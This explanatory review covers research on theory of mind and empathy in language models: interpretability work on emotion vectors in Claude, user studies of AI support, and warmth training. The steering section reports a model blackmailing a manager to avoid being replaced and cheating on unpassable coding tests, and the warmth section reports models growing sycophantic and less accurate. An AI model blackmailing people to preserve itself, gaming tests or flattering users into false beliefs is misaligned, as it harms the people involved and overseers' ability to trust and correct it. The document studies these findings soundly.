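In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) asked whether such failures come from a missing ability or from one that the model has but doesn't normally use. They tested three small public models on SimpleToM and three other sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, scoring 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour.

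They then tried several kinds of help. A one-sentence reminder in the prompt about the character's knowledge raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%. Brief training on a related question and its answer, reset before each new case, raised the score to only 37.1% by itself and to 69.7% with the reminder. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected, mostly by the reminder.

The help didn't always carry over from one question to another. When the researchers instead showed Llama a related question and answer in the prompt, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had led Llama to use what the character knew, both scores should have risen. Llama seems more likely to have learned something narrower about how to answer one type of question.

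The gap also depends heavily on the test. On OpenToM, which asks about longer stories with several characters, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, where people's states change over time, one model did better on questions about how states change than on questions about what they are. Saxena and colleagues also got different scores for the same Llama model than Gu and colleagues, who had reported 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. Small differences in wording and scoring evidently matter, so no single figure describes how well a model uses what it can infer.

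Neither study tested the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record on the Director Task, which suggests that the best models may have largely closed this kind of gap, at least in simple scenes. But most models in that experiment did worse when first asked about the director's view, whereas reminders about Mary made models better. Mentioning somebody's perspective in a prompt can evidently improve or worsen a model's answers, depending on how the model connects it to the next question.

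### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it reads and writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for representations of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", in four steps:

1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics. The instructions forbade it to name the emotion, so it had to convey it through actions, speech and circumstances.
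2. The researchers recorded Claude's internal activity as it processed each story. At any one layer of the model, this activity is a long list of numbers.
3. They averaged the lists for one emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. What remains is a vector, meaning a direction in which the activity tends to move when that emotion is present.
4. They removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral conversations.

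The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great because they have taken some Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user still said they felt great. The vector reflected how alarming the situation was, so it would have been wrong to read it as an estimate of what the user felt.

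Sofroniew and colleagues next added the vectors to Claude's activity while it worked, a technique called steering. In one scenario, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the manager in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks whose tests couldn't be passed honestly, Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they increased it. Some of the cheating runs contained no emotional language, so a model's tone is a poor guide to these representations.

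Steering also changed how Claude treated vulnerable people, such as a user who was frightened because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Claude normally suggested politely that this was coincidence. Strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude call the paintings a gift and encourage the belief, while weakening it made Claude blunter. The vector also became more active just before Claude's replies, whatever the user was feeling. A warm reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out what somebody needs.

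These experiments show that the representations affect what Claude does, which a correlation alone couldn't show. Like much of companies' research on their own products, the experiments are limited because outsiders can't examine Claude's internal activity to repeat them.

### Whether the same representation serves for Claude and the user

Bennett and Maruyama define a mirror symbol as one that is active both when an agent undergoes something and when it observes another undergoing it. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for something similar by generating conversations in which the user and the assistant had different emotions, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. They looked for vectors representing each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn, and found two distinct sets across these four cases.

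| | During the user's turn | During Claude's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's emotion | Present-speaker vectors | Other-speaker vectors |
| Claude's emotion | Other-speaker vectors | Present-speaker vectors |

The same vector represents the writer's sadness whether the writer is the user or the assistant. A different and almost unrelated vector represents the sadness of whoever isn't writing. Replacing the user and the assistant with two ordinary characters made little difference, so neither set of vectors is specific to Claude. The vectors from the stories mostly matched the set for whoever is writing.

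This partly resembles a mirror symbol, because the model reuses one representation of an emotion for itself and for others, but the reuse depends on whose turn it is to speak. When Claude replies to a grieving user, the other-speaker vectors represent the user's grief and the present-speaker vectors represent the emotion of the reply. A mirror symbol would be the same for both speakers. Claude's vectors have the advantage of separating the two speakers' emotions, which Bennett and Maruyama's agent had no mechanism for doing. The separation isn't complete, because the other-speaker vectors also seem to include how the present speaker might react.

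The bigger difference is where the representations come from. A mirror symbol gets its content from the agent's own past experiences, as measured by something like pain or hunger. Claude's vectors appear to come mainly from learning to predict human writing, which requires keeping track of what characters feel. An author can likewise make a character's desperation drive the plot without feeling desperate themselves. Nothing in the study suggests that training made Claude keep the "desperate" vector low, the way a robot with a feeling-like objective would keep its damage signal low.

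Sofroniew and colleagues call their findings "functional emotions" and say that the results don't show that Claude feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained a separate detector to find a speaker's hidden emotion, and it was right in 76% of test cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples.

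A state that makes an agent cut corners and act rashly does play a small part of desperation's role, as a functionalist might reply, but it plays the same part for a fictional character. And although persistence may be the wrong standard for a language model, which can look back at earlier text when it needs to, neither point is a reason to think that the model feels pain.

Independent researchers have found related representations in other models. According to Sofroniew and colleagues' review, Tak and colleagues found representations of the emotions a model infers in characters, and Zhao and colleagues found representations of users' emotional states. Zhu and colleagues could detect a model's representation of whether a character held a belief, and altering it changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots represent a user's age, gender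 and social class, and that changing these representations changed the replies. This work supports the claim that language models contain information about people's minds, but SimpleToM shows that a model can have this information and still answer as if it didn't.

### Changing the estimate and watching the response

A detector that reads a person's state from a model's activity shows that the information is there. To show that the model relies on it, researchers have to change the internal estimate and see whether the response changes as it would if the person's state had changed. Write *o* for what the model has read, *ŝ* for its internal estimate and *r* for its response. Let *o*′ be a version of the text in which the person is in a different state, *s*′. A model that relies on its estimate should satisfy:

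P(*r* | *o*, with *ŝ* set to *s*′) ≈ P(*r* | *o*′)

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have spilled steaming coffee on their hand, and it recommends cold water in 90% of its replies. When the coffee is iced, it does so in 5%. Researchers then keep the steaming version of the text, but replace the internal activity that seems to represent the burn with the corresponding activity from the iced version. If the model relies on that activity, it should now recommend cold water about 5% of the time. If the figure stays near 90%, the advice probably comes from somewhere else, such as a direct link between "steaming coffee" and "cold water". The researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the model used the word "steaming" to restore the activity they had replaced.

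A drop in the figure isn't enough, because damaging almost any part of a model can change its answers. A random change of the same size should have much less effect. The edit also shouldn't change the model's answers about other people. If the user's brother burned himself on the same coffee, the model should still recommend cold water for him. And the edit should change every answer that depends on the user's state, so the model should also stop predicting a blister, and its replies should no longer include questions about how much the burn hurts.

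SimpleToM would suit this test. Researchers could change a model's estimate of Mary from unaware to aware of the mould. If the model predicts her behaviour from her knowledge, it should switch its answer from "pay" to "report" and start to judge that paying was unreasonable. The change should make no difference if the model answers from the mould alone, because it will already have said "report".

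The existing experiments meet parts of this standard. Zhu and colleagues' work comes closest, because they altered a representation of what somebody else believed. Anthropic's steering changed Claude's behaviour in ways that fit the emotion, such as more blackmail with more desperation. But those vectors mostly represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, so steering them during Claude's turn altered the role Claude was playing. A more relevant experiment for empathy would alter the vectors that represent the other speaker's emotion, so that Claude represents a calm user as frightened, and compare its reply with its reply to a user who really is frightened.

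Passing would only show that a model relies on its estimate, which could be wrong. Claude's reaction to the Tylenol message illustrates this risk, since a model could consistently rely on a representation of danger that its designers had mistaken for one of fear. Researchers would also have to compare the estimate with what the person reports feeling, especially when that differs from what the situation suggests.

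## What studies of chatbot users show about machine empathy

People who confide in a chatbot can't inspect its internal activity, so they judge its empathy by what it writes. Most studies of users also ask people how empathic a reply seems. People usually rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. But they rate the same words lower when they think an AI wrote them, and when given a choice, they pick a human somewhat more often than an AI.

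### Ratings of AI and human replies

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on an internet forum. Clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that they rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But doctors may be more brusque with strangers online than with their own patients. Of the eight studies of empathy in the review, one found no significant difference, and in the others AI generally scored as high as doctors or higher.

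In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared AI's replies with those of trained crisis responders. Their 556 participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones AI had written.

The raters in these experiments were onlookers. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) instead asked the people who needed support how heard they felt. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard if they believed the reply came from an AI.

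### The same words with a different label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments on this label effect, with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. According to the preprint's summary, people found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI, although nobody had suggested this to them.

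One of the nine experiments compared replies that emphasised understanding the person, sharing their feelings, or caring about them. The label made almost no difference for understanding, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, but it did for sharing and caring. People seem willing to believe that a machine can work out how they feel, but not that it feels anything itself or cares what happens to them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) likewise found, in six studies with 3,341 people, that expectations about AI's capacity to feel affect how people experience its support.

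Only the label changed, so the replies labelled as human can't have contained a better estimate of anyone's state. The ratings therefore partly measure what readers believe about the writer.

### Choosing a human and preferring the AI's reply

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose who would reply to them. In the first two experiments, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had just died. For each situation, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. Undergraduate research assistants and GPT-4o had written the replies in advance.

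The third experiment used better human replies, some from crisis responders and some that the researchers had selected for quality. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. They later received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. The table shows how often people chose a human and how much higher AI replies scored on a seven-point scale. The scores are for overall quality in the first experiment and for empathy in the others.

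| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined situations | 195 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own situations | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

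Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans is consistent but modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and last experiments mostly chose AI. Participants could switch decks without penalty, so some may have tried both out of curiosity. Rubin and colleagues found stronger evidence of a preference, since their participants were willing to wait a substantial time for a human reply.

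AI's lead was much smaller in the third experiment, so much of its lead in the first two probably reflects how well the research assistants wrote. The fourth experiment has a different weakness, because the human and AI replies addressed different situations. Each person got a human reply about a situation where they had wanted a human, and an AI reply about one where they had wanted an AI. If people took their more painful problems to humans, the humans had a harder task than the AI.

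The paradox could arise even if people know what they want, because they may value a human's attention as well as the quality of the reply. Suppose someone finds AI's reply better by 0.3 points, but a human's attention is worth 0.5 points to them whatever the human writes. They will choose the human and still truthfully rate AI's reply higher, as a parent may prefer their child's drawing to one they think is better.

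These experiments give mixed support to Anat Perry's argument that empathy matters because it requires effort from the giver. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to take more effort, and in two of the experiments this relationship was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. They may have been answering as if the AI were a person, or judging by how much care the text seemed to show.

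Perry is one of Rubin's co-authors, while Cameron and Inzlicht helped write *In praise of empathic AI*. Researchers who disagree about the value of machine empathy have found much the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern reflects what either side hoped to find.

### Why practical suggestions help

Psychologists at Manchester and Durham tried to find out what makes AI's messages comforting. Their five studies, with 1,233 people in total, compared messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). The messages addressed everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

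In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, two of the psychologists involved describe one experiment in which 390 people imagined a situation involving anger, fear or sadness and read a message without being told its source. They rated AI's messages as more supportive than human ones for anger and fear, but there was no reliable difference for sadness. In the fear situations, AI's messages made people calmer than human messages did but didn't reduce their fear any further.

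In the preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an experiment with 188 people pointed to what the researchers call actionable support as the source of AI's advantage. This means specific suggestions that the person can carry out, such as a breathing exercise or a way to rethink the problem. These suggestions helped whether AI or a human wrote them, and people found human messages with comparable suggestions just as supportive as AI's. An earlier experiment with 196 people tested whether AI's advantage came from being better at validation, which means acknowledging people's feelings and treating them as understandable, and found that validation didn't account for it.

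Yin and colleagues seem to disagree. They think AI succeeded partly because it avoided making too many practical suggestions, which may make people feel less heard. Both results can be true if one manageable suggestion helps and a long list doesn't. The studies also asked about different things, feeling calmer and feeling heard. The Manchester and Durham psychologists advise asking first whether the person wants advice.

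A breathing exercise suits nearly anyone who is anxious, so a chatbot can suggest one without knowing much about the person. Other suggestions require knowing more about the person, and a chatbot that tells someone with a broken ankle to go for a walk has failed to estimate something important about them. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from each kind of suggestion.

All of these comparisons used brief messages, and most of the human writers were strangers to the recipients. They provide little evidence about support from a friend, who knows the person and can do things with them, such as going for a walk.

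### What a high rating can't show

A reply can score well without any estimate of the individual's state. In Wenger and colleagues' first three experiments, the writers finished their replies before the participants arrived. Participants in the first experiment described in three words how each situation made them feel, but no writer saw those words. The writers knew only the situation, so at best they could have estimated how a typical person would feel in it.

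Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that language models have learned a popular template for sounding empathic. They sorted the language of empathic replies into ten tactics, including paraphrasing what the person said and validating their feelings, and argue that models use these consistently. For example, a model might restate the problem, then describe the person's reaction as understandable and offer encouragement. To write such a reply, the model needs the facts of the situation but not much knowledge of how this person feels about them.

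Asking questions would be a better sign that a chatbot is trying to find out what a user feels. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (2026) examined how three leading models answered simulated messages about emotional problems. Nearly every reply validated the user's experience, and two thirds explained why the emotion had arisen, but only about a third invited the user to reflect on it. Claude invited reflection in roughly two thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than one in ten. Gemini also more often named emotions that the user hadn't mentioned. These could be perceptive inferences or wrong guesses, and nobody can tell which without the person's own account of what they felt.

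Yin and colleagues also found that AI detected emotions better than people did, which is closer to a test of state estimation. But this result is separate from the ratings, and a model could detect an emotion correctly without that changing its reply.

### Swapping the replies

An experiment could separate the two by giving people replies meant for somebody else. It would go as follows:

1. People describe a difficult situation, then privately report what they feel about it.
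2. Researchers pair people whose situations are similar but whose feelings differ.
3. The chatbot writes a reply to each description. The researchers remove details that would reveal whose situation it was, such as a manager's name.
4. Each person rates both replies without knowing which one was for them.

Suppose Ana and Ben have both missed a promotion. Ana is furious, while Ben is mainly ashamed. Let *R*(Ana, Ben) be Ana's rating of the reply written for Ben, and so on. The benefit of having a reply written for oneself is then:

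½ [*R*(Ana, Ana) + *R*(Ben, Ben) − *R*(Ana, Ben) − *R*(Ben, Ana)]

If Ana rates the reply written for her 6.2 and Ben's 5.8, and Ben rates his own 5.6 and Ana's 5.4, the benefit is 0.3 points. The four ratings average 5.75, so these replies might beat a human's, but very little of their score depends on who they were written for. The formula uses all four ratings so that differences between raters and between replies cancel out. If Ana is a generous rater, both of her ratings go up, and if one reply is better written, both people will rate it higher.

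A benefit near zero would suggest that the replies were generic, or that the chatbot had misjudged both people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the chatbot to state what each person felt before writing its replies, and compare its answers with the private reports. Replies from close friends would be a useful comparison, because friends may know that Ben blames himself for everything.

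Wenger and colleagues' four experiments only partly carry out this test. The first three used stock replies and the fourth used replies to participants' own situations, but nobody in the fourth rated a reply meant for another person. Participants rated AI replies higher than human ones in all four, so AI's advantage doesn't depend on replies to a person's own situation, though such replies may make it larger or smaller.

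### What happens when a model learns to sound warm

If users like warm replies, companies have a reason to train their models to write them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

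The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with verifiable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some messages, the user also expressed a feeling, a false belief, or both. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

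| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7 percentage points is a lot. On medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points.

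The extra training doesn't seem to have damaged the models in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on one of them. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, the cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, without the extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Warmth itself is a likely cause, but not a certain one, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

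Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the connection between warmth and lower accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would make it less accurate. They tested models from 2024, and companies may use more sophisticated training. But OpenAI has withdrawn one update to GPT-4o's personality because it made the model too agreeable.

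These models learned by copying warm replies, and nobody rewarded them for pleasing users. Rewarding high ratings could make the problem worse, because people can give high ratings for agreement as well as for warmth. Suppose a cook tells a chatbot that their burnt palm has gone white and numb and hardly hurts, and that they're sure it's nothing. A deep burn can destroy the nerves that signal pain, so the cook needs a doctor. If such users give 6 points to a reply that kindly agrees with them and 5 to one that kindly sends them to hospital, training on ratings will favour the first.

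Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide. A designer who wanted empathy could also reward a model for correctly estimating what users say they feel. That alone wouldn't protect the cook, because the chatbot could correctly estimate that the palm hardly hurts and that the cook wants reassurance, and then reassure the cook. The warm models' errors increased most when users said they were sad, so the models were responding to information about the user's state, but not to the user's benefit.
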